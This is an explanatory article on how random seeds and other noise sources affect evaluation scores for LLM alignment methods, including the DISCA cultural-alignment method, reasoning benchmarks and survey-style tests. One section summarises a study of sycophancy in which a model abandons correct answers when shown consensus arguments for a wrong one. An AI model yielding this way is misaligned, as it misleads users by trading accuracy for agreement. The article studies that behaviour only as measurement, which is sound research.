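# Seed variability and noise floors in evaluations of stochastic LLM alignment methods

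## Seeds, noise floors and the country benchmark

An alignment method is a procedure for bringing a language model's outputs closer to some human target, such as what its users want or what people in a given country say they prefer. Many of these methods use random numbers. Some use them in training, which changes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds). Others leave the weights alone and draw random numbers each time the model answers. Either way, the same method can get different scores on the same test. Papers often lead with a single run, so readers may not be able to tell whether a method that beat the unmodified model would do so again if only the random numbers changed.

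The running example here is DISCA (Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment), from *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). DISCA shifts a model's choices between two answers towards the moral preferences of a chosen country without changing the model's weights, using four survey-based character descriptions, called personas, and a small random search. On Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, it cut the average distance from human preferences in 20 countries from .454 for the model without DISCA ("vanilla" Phi-4) to .346. The .346 comes from one run, as do the DISCA scores of the other six models in the paper's main comparison.

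### What can change between two runs

Computers make these random numbers with a generator, a program that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The seed fully determines the sequence, so seed 42 gives the same numbers every time, and seed 101 gives different ones. Running the code again with seed 42 therefore checks that the code is reproducible, but finding out how the results would change with other random numbers requires running it with different seeds.

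The effect of a new seed depends on where the program uses its random draws. In training, the program typically starts some or all of the weights at random values and shuffles the order of the examples, so a new training seed produces a different model. When a model answers, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently. An inference-time method, which acts while the model is answering, can add its own random draws in the part that adjusts the answers (the controller), and a controller seed changes only those draws. The test questions are also a sample from a larger pool, and a different sample would have given a different score.

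DISCA's random draws all happen at inference. For DISCA, "fixed weights and fixed data" means that a repeat with a new controller seed keeps the same model, prompts, character descriptions and human targets, and the same test scenarios in the same order. Dao-Sy and colleagues randomly drew each country's scenarios from the pool with a fixed seed and then shuffled them with seed 42. The order matters because DISCA carries information from earlier scenarios over to later ones. DISCA also reads the model's scores for the two answer tokens, A and B, directly instead of sampling a token at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this wherever a test allows it, because it removes one source of variation completely.

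Fixing the seed does not remove all variation between runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, lists hardware, the environment in which a system runs and the evaluation procedure as sources of variability alongside sampling. For instance, graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on two runs, which slightly changes the rounding, so even a careful repeat with the same seed can give a slightly different result.

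The noise floor of a score is its spread across repeated evaluations that differ only in specified random draws. A test has separate floors for controller seeds, training seeds and new test items, so the claim that "the noise is small" is incomplete unless it specifies which draws varied. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates the noise in question-and-answer tests. Prediction noise is the variation when a model answers the same question again, data noise is the variation from using a finite sample of questions, and total noise combines the two.

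The gap between these quantities can be large. Miller considers a case where every answer is right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two thirds of the variance in a question's score then comes from sampling the answer, and one third from the choice of question. Rerunning that test on the same questions would capture only the variance from sampling answers. Reruns of DISCA would capture a smaller share of the variance, because DISCA does not sample answers.

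Dao-Sy and colleagues measured one noise floor. They ran DISCA with controller seeds 42, 101 and 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the standard deviation of the 20-country average across seeds was about .0002. That is tiny compared with the gain of .108 on Phi-4. But it covers only variation from the controller's draws, and applying it to Phi-4 assumes that Phi-4 behaves like the two Qwen models. That assumption may well be right, though the paper has no second Phi-4 seed to check it.

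### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose that a method runs with three seeds and scores .350, .353 and .356 (invented numbers). The mean is .353. To get the standard deviation, take each score's distance from the mean (−.003, 0 and +.003), square the distances, add them up, divide by one less than the number of scores and take the square root:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(-.003)^2 + 0^2 + (.003)^2}{3-1}} = .003$$

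This number is how far a single run typically lands from the mean, about .003, so a fourth seed scoring .349 or .357 would not be surprising. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of this spread but does not make it smaller, just as measuring more people does not make their heights more alike.

The standard error describes the mean instead. Averages of several runs vary less than single runs do, because high and low scores partly cancel, and for independent runs the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number:

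$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{.003}{\sqrt{3}} \approx .0017$$

With nine seeds and the same spread, the standard error would be .001. "±" is ambiguous unless it is defined, because the standard deviation and the standard error differ by a factor of 1.7 here and would differ by a factor of three with nine seeds. For a headline result from one seed, the standard deviation is the relevant quantity because the published number is one run, not an average. The standard deviation has to be estimated from repeated runs, of the same system if possible, because a single score has no spread.

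A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Miller gives the usual 95% interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for the three scores is roughly .350 to .356. The factor 1.96 assumes many observations. With only three seeds, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, and the standard correction (Student's t distribution) replaces 1.96 with 4.30. This widens the interval to about .346 to .360, more than twice the original width. The "95%" describes the procedure. If someone repeated the exercise many times with three fresh seeds each time, and the scores followed a bell curve, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the long-run average.

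That long-run average is an average over seeds, so an interval from three controller seeds doesn't reflect variation across test questions. It can be very narrow even if the score would shift a lot on different questions.

### MultiTP and its human targets

The scores in the DISCA comparison come from MultiTP (Multilingual Trolley Problems), a benchmark that Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) built for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. In each item, a self-driving car with failed brakes will hit one of two groups, and the model has to say which group to save. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 18 types that include a girl, an elderly man, an athlete, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 vignettes in English and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. They phrased every scenario with the two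 groups in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, for a total of 98,440.

Most of the scenarios vary one of six moral attributes and hold the rest equal. The attributes are species (humans or animals), gender (women or men), age (young or elderly), fitness (fit or unfit), social value (high or low status) and the number of lives (more or fewer). For example, a choice between two girls and two elderly women varies only age.

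The human data come from the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It presented the same kind of dilemma to people around the world and gathered about 40 million responses. According to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later analysis of the data, each respondent saw 13 scenarios and some did not answer them all. Each country's target is therefore an average over many respondents who each gave only a few answers, and the number of respondents differs between countries. Jin and colleagues kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.

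Dao-Sy and colleagues use 20 of those countries and 310 scenarios for each, which they selected in near-equal numbers for the six attributes, so about 52 per attribute. The model reads each scenario in one of the country's own languages and answers with A or B. Jin and colleagues had recorded which group the model chose. Dao-Sy and colleagues record the probability of the choice, a number between 0 and 1, and average it over all the scenarios that test one attribute in one country:

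$$m_d^{(c)} = \frac{1}{|S_d^{(c)}|}\sum_{x \in S_d^{(c)}} p_{\text{spare}}(x)$$

Here $c$ is the country, $d$ the attribute, $S_d^{(c)}$ the set of scenarios and $p_{\text{spare}}(x)$ the probability that the model spares the side with the listed trait (humans, women, the young, the fit, people of high status, the larger group) in scenario $x$. If three age scenarios had probabilities of .9, .6 and .3 for sparing the young, the average would be .6.

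The paper calls this average the Average Marginal Component Effect, or AMCE. The term comes from survey research, where it instead means how much the chance of sparing a group changes, on average, when one trait of the group changes. This original AMCE runs from −1 to 1, and the released human figures are on this scale. Dao-Sy and colleagues convert them with $(1 + \text{AMCE})/2$, so a converted value of .5 means no preference. If people spare the young in 75% of cases and the elderly in 25%, the original AMCE is .5 and the converted value is .75, which is the rate at which people spare the young.

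### From six rates to one score

Six averages make a list, or vector, of six numbers for the model, $m$, and there is a matching vector $h$ for the people of the country. The misalignment score (MIS) is the straight-line distance between the two:

$$\text{MIS} = \lVert m - h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} (m_d - h_d)^2}$$

It is 0 for a perfect match and cannot exceed $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45. The values in this example are invented:

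| Attribute | Model $m$ | Humans $h$ | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | .90 | .80 | +.10 | .0100 |
| Gender | .60 | .55 | +.05 | .0025 |
| Age | .50 | .70 | −.20 | .0400 |
| Fitness | .55 | .60 | −.05 | .0025 |
| Social value | .85 | .65 | +.20 | .0400 |
| Number of lives | .55 | .75 | −.20 | .0400 |
| Sum | | | | .1350 |

The model's MIS for this country is the square root of .1350, or .367. Because the differences are squared, the three differences of .20 make up almost nine tenths of the sum, while gender and fitness together add very little. Squaring also removes the sign of each difference, so a model that favours the young too much gets the same penalty as one that favours them too little by the same amount.

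Because MIS compares rates, a model that always sides with the majority can score worse than one that chooses at random. In the invented country, a majority prefers the listed side on all six attributes. A model that always chose that side would have six rates of 1 and an MIS of .823, while one that tossed a coin for every decision would have six rates of .5 and a better MIS of .477. Jin and colleagues saw the first pattern in GPT-4o Mini, which had the worst score of their 19 models, largely because it tended to pick the same side every time where people were divided.

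Each country gets its own MIS. The headline number, the macro MIS, is the plain average of all 20, so Romania counts as much as China. (Jin and colleagues weighted their global score by the number of speakers of each language, which is one reason not to compare figures across the two papers.) Dividing a macro MIS by $\sqrt{6}$ gives a rough typical error per attribute. For Phi-4, that error falls from about 19 percentage points to about 14 with DISCA. The average conceals that two of the 20 countries got worse.

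This averaging can also reduce the effect of random noise on the macro MIS. Suppose a new seed changes the model's probability in one age scenario by .5, which is a large change. The country has about 52 age scenarios, so its age rate moves by about .01. In the invented example, a shift of the age rate from .50 to .51 lowers the country's MIS by about .005, which changes the macro MIS over 20 countries by less than .0003. Dao-Sy and colleagues report a seed-to-seed standard deviation of .0002, about what one such change among 6,200 scenarios would produce. Noise that shifts many scenarios in the same direction would not average out this way, and a small standard deviation in the macro MIS is compatible with much larger variation in a single country.

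A lower MIS means that the model's choices are closer to the preferences people reported, not that those choices are right. Jin and colleagues present the human data as a description of how people respond to dilemmas, including their cultural biases, and Dao-Sy and colleagues attach the same caveat to their own results. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of text and virtual-reality versions of traffic dilemmas, goes further and says that such forced-choice studies are not meant as a blueprint for self-driving cars, although they can show where moral intuition conflicts with theory or regulation. In Germany, for example, an ethics commission of the transport ministry ruled out decisions based on personal characteristics such as age, which conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young. A model that obeyed that rule by sparing the young exactly half the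 time would have a higher MIS than an otherwise identical model that matched the public's preference.

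## Measured seed noise in other alignment methods and evaluations

DISCA's macro MIS has a standard deviation of about 0.0002 across controller seeds. In other methods and tests, a new seed can change the model's weights, its sampled answers or the questions. The measured gaps between the best and worst seeds range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Because the scores use different units, the size of a spread is informative mainly when compared with the difference the researchers wanted to detect.

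### Training seeds

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured how training results varied when only the seed changed. They wanted models to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek, so that a Greek user can read and check the reasoning. They used supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example answers. Their main model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has about 36 billion weights and uses about 4 billion for each token. They trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Here the seed sets the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the training examples.

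One study trained the same configuration on the same set of about 59,000 examples with three seeds, then tested each model on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. The most probable token was always chosen, so sampling added no noise.

| Training seed | Mean accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Reasoning length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
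| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The standard deviation of the mean accuracy across three training runs is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call this training noise roughly twice the error usually quoted for a 1,000-question test, which is ±3.4 points and reflects only the choice of questions. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5. Both ratios are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. They report a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

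Two runs landed near 76 and one near 69, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the failure rate at roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. They attribute the failure to the model answering "unknown" when the correct answer is "true". The logic questions have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and in one of their models a change of seed cut accuracy on "true" items from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. Because this shift affects many questions at once, a longer test would not average it away.

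The choice of seed could also have changed the conclusion about fine-tuning. The unmodified model scored 77.2 on the same questions, so fine-tuning appears to lower the score by 1 point with seed 42 and by 8.5 points with seed 43. Before comparing seeds, the researchers had attributed the flat accuracy to their training data and built five more datasets to fix it. None of the differences between datasets was as large as the 7.7 points between the best and worst seed. For example, training on about 15,600 examples selected for well-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on a random set of the same size gave 69.0.

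One difference in accuracy did hold up, a gap of 6.9 points associated with a second phase of training on ordinary instruction data. It is smaller than the gap between seeds 43 and 44, but it is based on 15 separately trained models instead of two. A permutation test, which checks how often randomly relabelling the models would produce a gap that large, gave a probability of .0008. So an effect smaller than the range between single runs can still be credible if it is measured across enough runs.

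The same three models differed little in the language and length of their reasoning. The unmodified Qwen model wrote none of its 1,000 reasoning traces in Greek, while the typical trace from each of the three fine-tuned models was entirely Greek. Some of this consistency is automatic, because the share of Greek cannot exceed 100%. Reasoning length has no such ceiling, so it is a better test. Median length fell from 1,010 words to between 132 and 152, a drop about 80 times the standard deviation across seeds. I therefore expect the claim that fine-tuning changed the language and length of the reasoning to hold up with new seeds, unlike most of the claims about accuracy.

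The share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the three fine-tuning seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later reduced this share from 24% to 2.5% in their released Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. Measuring the noise floor for this 21.5-point drop would require repeating the reinforcement learning. The range across fine-tuning seeds is larger than the drop, but it is not the relevant comparison because the reinforcement learning started from a single fine-tuned model. The share stayed flat in a control with random rewards, so further training alone is unlikely to have caused the drop, but the control does not measure how much the result varies between runs.

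Applying the 4.4-point figure to other systems requires the same kind of assumption as applying DISCA's Qwen measurements to Phi-4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured it for one recipe on one model family, and they say that using it for their other models assumes it transfers. They also leave open whether architecture affects seed noise. Most of their models send each token through only a few of many specialised blocks of weights, and this routing might amplify differences between seeds.

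### Sampled answers in reasoning tests

Noise behaves differently when a model's weights stay fixed and its answers are sampled. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and write out long reasoning before they answer. The tests included AIME24, with 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions. Zhu and colleagues kept the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable token, at the recommended 0.6 throughout. They cite *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) among earlier work on the effect of temperature.

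They first ran each model 64 times with fresh random draws. On AIME24, single runs of the 7B model scored anywhere from 36.7 to 70.0, with an average of 54.4 and a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The test is short, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. For 30 right-or-wrong problems and an average of 54.4%, the standard deviation from sampling both the problems and the answers would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{.544 \times .456}{30}} \approx .091$$

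or 9.1 points. Squaring the two figures gives about 44 and 83, so the sampled answers account for a little over half of the total variance. That is somewhat less than the two thirds in Miller's example, where difficulty was spread evenly.

Averaging works well against this kind of noise. With 64 runs, the standard error of the 7B model's average is 6.6/8, or about 0.8 points. A second set of 64 runs averaged 55.8, which is 1.4 points higher, but two such averages could easily differ by that much by chance.

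Zhu and colleagues then picked 16 seeds at random. With each seed, they ran every question 16 times and averaged the results. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 16 scores, with their standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.3 to 36.7 (4.8) | 36.1 to 46.0 (2.4) |
| 7B | 41.7 to 65.0 (5.8) | 51.0 to 58.6 (2.2) |
| 14B | 58.1 to 76.2 (4.7) | 58.8 to 64.4 (1.5) |
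| 32B | 66.7 to 75.0 (2.4) | 65.0 to 68.9 (1.2) |

On AIME24, the choice of seed can reverse the ranking of two models that are each run only once. The 7B model averages almost 15 points less than the 14B model over 64 runs, but it scored higher with two of the 16 seeds (65.0 against 62.7 with seed 7716, and 60.0 against 58.1 with seed 20000). The 14B model scored higher than the 32B model with six of the 16 seeds; their averages differ by only 2.6 points.

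On GPQA Diamond, the four models keep the same order whichever seeds are chosen, even if each model gets a different one. The best 7B score is 58.6 and the worst 14B score is 58.8. The larger number of questions explains much of the improvement. Noise from sampled answers is largely independent across questions, so it should shrink with the square root of the number of questions, here by a factor of about 2.6. For the 7B model, the predicted standard deviation is 2.3 points, close to the measured 2.2.

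Two models sampled with the same seed draw the same random numbers, but they assign different probabilities to the tokens, so those numbers lead to different choices and the texts diverge within a few words. Comparing the models on a shared seed is therefore no fairer than comparing them on two unrelated seeds.

### Sampled answers to cultural questions

Short answers to survey questions are closer to DISCA's task. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey. Researchers use these questions to place countries, and more recently language models, on a map of cultural values. One asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the wording fixed and asked each question with ten seeds, setting the temperature to 1 for the nine models they ran on their own machines. For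 each model and question, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten answers and compared it with the spread between the models' average answers.

Some models answered much more consistently than others. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer ten times on eight of the ten questions, while Yi-6B varied on all ten. On how justifiable homosexuality is, Yi-6B's answers had a standard deviation of 1.95 scale points, compared with 2.16 between the models, so a single answer from Yi-6B is a poor guide to where it stands relative to the others. Averaging ten answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.6, which is small enough to be useful. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, was the extreme case. Its answers on abortion had a standard deviation of 4.12, compared with 1.46 between the models, although only five of its ten answers were valid.

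Nguyen and Ahmad report that noise exceeded the spread between models for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, but their noise measure also includes the effect of rewording the prompt, so the figure is larger than it would be for seeds alone. When they combined the ten questions into a position on the map, the positions from the ten seeds were close together for most of the locally run models, compared with the distances between models. A combined score can be fairly steady even when its components are not, as with DISCA's macro MIS.

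### A different wrong answer for each question

A seed can also determine what the model sees in an evaluation. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an asserted opinion at the expense of accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 multiple-choice humanities questions that it could answer correctly with high confidence. Each prompt also contained arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a statement that all three agreed. The yield is the percentage of questions on which the model moves to the wrong answer. They measured it from the model's internal state just before it answers, so sampling does not affect it.

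Each question has three wrong options, and the seed determines which one the other models defend. A new seed changes that option and the arguments for it, while the questions and the tested model stay the same. With three seeds, the yield was 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50%, a standard deviation of 1.9 points. This is about as large as the error from the choice of questions. For the first seed, resampling the 400 questions gives a 95% interval of 71.75% to 80.00%, or a standard error of about 2.1 points.

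Noise of this size is too small to explain the paper's main practical result. When one of the three models argued for the correct answer instead, the yield fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. That drop is 37 times the standard deviation across assignments.

Smaller comparisons in the same paper are less certain. The yield was 81.00% when the prompt presented the three arguments anonymously and 75.75% when it named the models behind them. Both conditions used the same wrong options as targets, so neither had easier ones. But redrawing the targets changed the yield in the named condition by up to 3.75 points, and the gap between the conditions might also change. Showing that anonymous arguments persuade better would require repeating the comparison under each assignment of targets. Kumarappan and Mujoo make the more cautious claim that names add nothing beyond the statement of consensus.

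### Why a fixed seed may not fix the output

A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, but the probabilities being sampled from can still shift slightly with the order in which the processor adds numbers. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token.

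The order of additions can change for reasons unrelated to the request. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. A different batch size can change how the processor groups its additions, and so can splitting a model across several processors.

Most of these changes have no visible effect, because a token with a probability of .9 remains the most probable. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can decide which one the software picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and uses no random numbers. Long reasoning has thousands of points where this can happen. DISCA samples no tokens, so a rounding error remains a tiny change in a probability.

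Zhu and colleagues found that scores can vary between runs even when the seed is fixed. For each model, they repeated the same questions under 48 combinations of seed and test (16 seeds and three tests) and tracked whether the average score kept changing. For the 1.5B model, the average did not change after the first run in 37 combinations, or after the second run in the other 11. For the 14B model, it was still changing between the eighth and sixteenth runs in 44 of the 48. They do not give a cause. Rounding and batching are plausible causes, but splitting the model across processors cannot explain the variation, because the 14B model ran on a single processor.

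When repeated runs under the same seed differ, averaging them removes some of the noise from the results for the 16 seeds. Single runs of the 32B model on AIME24 ranged from 60.0 to 83.3, while its 16 fixed-seed averages ranged only from 66.7 to 75.0. The narrow spread in the 32B row is therefore partly due to averaging, and a user who runs the model once should expect more variation.

### When an API has no seed control

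Some models are available only through an API that doesn't let users set a seed. Anthropic's API has no seed parameter, so in the survey study Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, which remove the random sampling that the other models' repeats were meant to measure. The model's seed standard deviation was exactly zero on all ten questions, which they call a lower bound. A user who samples answers in the normal way may see a good deal of variation. The model's answers were not rigid in general, since most rewordings of the prompt changed its answer on homosexuality.

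Researchers can measure noise without a seed parameter, although they can't reproduce a particular run. They can send the same request many times at the usual temperature and measure the spread of the answers, since each request draws fresh random numbers. The requests should be close together in time, because companies can update a model without notice, and an update would look like noise.

Identical answers across properly sampled repeats do not rule out variation. A model with a 26% chance of answering differently each time would still give the same answer ten times in a row about 5% of the time ($.74^{10} \approx .05$), so ten repeats cannot exclude a model that changes its answer one time in four. The answer scale can also hide variation, because on a question with four options, the probabilities behind an answer can shift considerably before a different option appears.

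Averages can also agree by chance. Zhu and colleagues twice averaged 64 runs of the 1.5B model on AIME24 and got 31.2 both times. They used the difference of 0.0 as the baseline fluctuation for judging other changes to the test. But given the spread they report between single runs, two such averages would typically differ by about a point, so a one-point change would exceed their baseline even if it were only noise.

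### The measurements compared

The last column of the table gives a difference from the same study as the spread, in the same units. Spreads in different units are not comparable, and even two spreads in percentage points may come from different kinds of redraw.

| What changed | Study and model | Repeats | Score and unit | Standard deviation | Difference for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
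| Training seed | Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 | Accuracy, percentage points | 4.4 | 0.5 between selected and random training examples |
| Training seed | Kirouane and Petrocheilos, same models | 3 | Reasoning length, words | 11 | About 870 fewer than the unmodified model |
| Sampled answers | Zhu and colleagues, 14B model | 16 | AIME24 accuracy, percentage points | 4.7 | 2.6 behind the 32B model |
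| Sampled answers | Zhu and colleagues, 14B model | 16 | GPQA Diamond accuracy, percentage points | 1.5 | 6.1 behind the 32B model |
| Sampled answers | Nguyen and Ahmad, Yi-6B | 10 | Answer on homosexuality, scale of 1 to 10 | 1.95 | Standard deviation of 2.16 between models |
| Assigned wrong answers | Kumarappan and Mujoo, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | Yield, percentage points | 1.9 | 70.5 drop with one dissenting model |

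## Calculating a noise floor and choosing the number of seeds

A new seed can shift the scores on all questions in the same direction, or it can raise some and lower others so that the changes largely cancel. A simple model separates these two effects from the effect of which questions happen to be on the test, which helps determine whether more questions or more seeds would make a score more precise.

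### Splitting the error into three parts

Suppose a method answers the same $n$ questions under each of $S$ seeds. Its score on question $i$ with seed $s$ is a sum of four parts:

$$y_{is} = \mu + q_i + t_s + e_{is}$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's long-run average. The question effect $q_i$ is how much easier or harder question $i$ is than the average question, whatever the seed. The seed effect $t_s$ raises or lowers the score on every question by the same amount. The residual $e_{is}$ is everything left over, such as a lucky answer to one question under one seed. Let $A$, $B$ and $E$ be the variances of the question effects, the seed effects and the residuals.

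The final score is the average of all $nS$ results. It contains only $n$ different question effects, because every seed faces the same questions, so they contribute a variance of $A/n$. It contains $S$ different seed effects, which contribute $B/S$. The residuals are $nS$ separate numbers and contribute $E/(nS)$. If the three effects are independent, their variances add up:

$$\text{Var(mean)} = \frac{A}{n} + \frac{B}{S} + \frac{E}{nS}$$

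Rerunning the method on the same questions with new seeds leaves the question effects unchanged, so the first term doesn't contribute to the variance between single runs. That variance is $B + E/n$, and its square root is the seed standard deviation, the noise floor for those random draws.

Randomness in sampling answers contributes almost only to $E$, because the software draws fresh random numbers for each question and luck on one question doesn't affect luck on the next. A training seed also contributes to $B$, because it produces one set of weights that answers every question. The excess of "unknown" answers in the Greek fine-tuning study was an effect of this kind, shared across questions. The formula divides $B$ by the number of seeds but not by the number of questions.

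DISCA lies in between. It keeps a running average of its decisions for a country and, after the first 50 scenarios, blends that average into each new decision. A random draw in one scenario therefore also affects later ones. The draw's weight in the running average shrinks by a tenth with each new scenario, so it halves after about seven scenarios. DISCA starts over with each country.

As an example, take a test of 1,000 right-or-wrong questions with $A = .12$ and $E = .09$. These values fit a model that gets 70% of the questions right, since the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is then $.7 \times .3 = .21$. With $B = .0004$, a new seed typically shifts the whole score by 2 percentage points, because $\sqrt{.0004} = .02$. For one seed, the variance is

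$$\frac{.12}{1000} + \frac{.0004}{1} + \frac{.09}{1000} = .00061$$

and the standard error is its square root, .0247, or 2.47 points. The table gives the standard error in points for the other cases.

| | One seed | Five seeds | Unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 0$ | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| $B = .0004$ | 2.47 | 1.48 | 1.10 |

$B$ is 300 times smaller than $A$, yet it accounts for two thirds of the variance of a single run, because averaging over the test's 1,000 questions divides $A$ and $E$ by 1,000 but does not reduce $B$. If $B$ were zero, using ten times as many questions would cut the one-seed error from 1.45 to .46 points. With $B$ at .0004, it would cut the error only from 2.47 to 2.05 points.

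A single run cannot distinguish the two rows because the usual standard error, which uses only the spread of the 1,000 question scores, is 1.45 points in both. Only a second seed could show that the true error is 2.47.

### How large prediction noise and data noise are

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* splits the variance in the same way for sampled answers, where there is no shared seed effect. Its data noise corresponds to $A$, its prediction noise to $E$, and its total noise to both. The calculation divides prediction noise by the number of questions, which is right if each question gets fresh random draws but would understate the noise from a training seed that all the questions share.

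Averaging several answers to each question reduces $E$ but not $A$. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and using more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

The gain is larger for comparisons between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* takes the difference between two models' scores on each question and analyzes the variance of those differences. It covers every pair of models on many tests, using millions of results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, had 1,000 answers per question, enough to split the variance into prediction noise and data noise. The leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had one attempt per task, so the paper could estimate only their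 total.

The total variance of the difference between two models was usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. For two models that solve about 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is therefore about $\sqrt{.21/500}$, or 2 points. A gap smaller than about 4 points could be due to chance. Readers can apply this rule to published scores without error bars.

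Prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in these comparisons. Measured in standard errors, it was about twice as large on MATH500, and about six times as large when two training runs that started from the same model were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Similar models tend to fail the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the question effects but not the randomness from sampling answers. With a ratio of six, averaging 36 answers per task would reduce prediction noise to the level of data noise and total noise to about a quarter of its original size.

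On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models problem by problem and averaging many answers lowers the smallest significant difference between them from about 12 points to between 2 and 4 when both score near 50%. In the SWE-bench comparison, the gap between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5. This is good evidence that these two trained models differ, but it does not show that the better training recipe would score higher again with a new training seed, because the analysis contains only one run of each recipe.

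### Designs with more sources of error

Real evaluations have more than two sources of variation. Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics first developed for exam scores and ratings, handles them with crossed designs, in which every seed is paired with every question, judge or prompt wording. The analyst estimates a variance for each source and for their combinations. In a decision study, the analyst then uses formulas like the one above to predict the error of untried designs.

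Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied the theory to a small task outside language modelling. Two neural networks, one with a memory and one without, learned to find a red ball in a grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained each with 30 seeds, tested every trained network on 64 maps, and then replayed the tests three times with new random actions. For the network without memory, the variances for a single attempt at a map were:

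| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Map | .0911 |
| Training seed | .0032 |
| Combination of seed and map | .0184 |
| Random actions | .1313 |

In the notation used here, $A$ is .0911, $B$ is .0032 and $E$ is the sum of the last two rows, .1497. $E$ is 47 times as large as $B$, but dividing $E$ by 64 maps leaves .0023, less than the .0032 from the training seed, so replaying the tests helps only a little. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 5-point gap between the two networks requires 43 seeds with one evaluation of each network and 36 with three.

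The number of seeds needed depends on the metric as well as the method, because evaluation noise can account for a different share of the variance in each metric. One metric was a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task, which depended on its score crossing a threshold twice in a row. Re-evaluating the same weights changed this verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with a memory, and 76% of the variance came from the evaluation. Using three evaluations instead of one reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs from 93 to 46.

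In some evaluations, running more seeds is a poor use of compute. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 calls. The largest part of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 3% and take 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

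### What three seeds can reveal

If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard result shows how rough a standard deviation from a few seeds is. It gives a 95% interval for the true value $\sigma$ from the estimate $s$:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{\chi^2_{.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{\chi^2_{.025}}}$$

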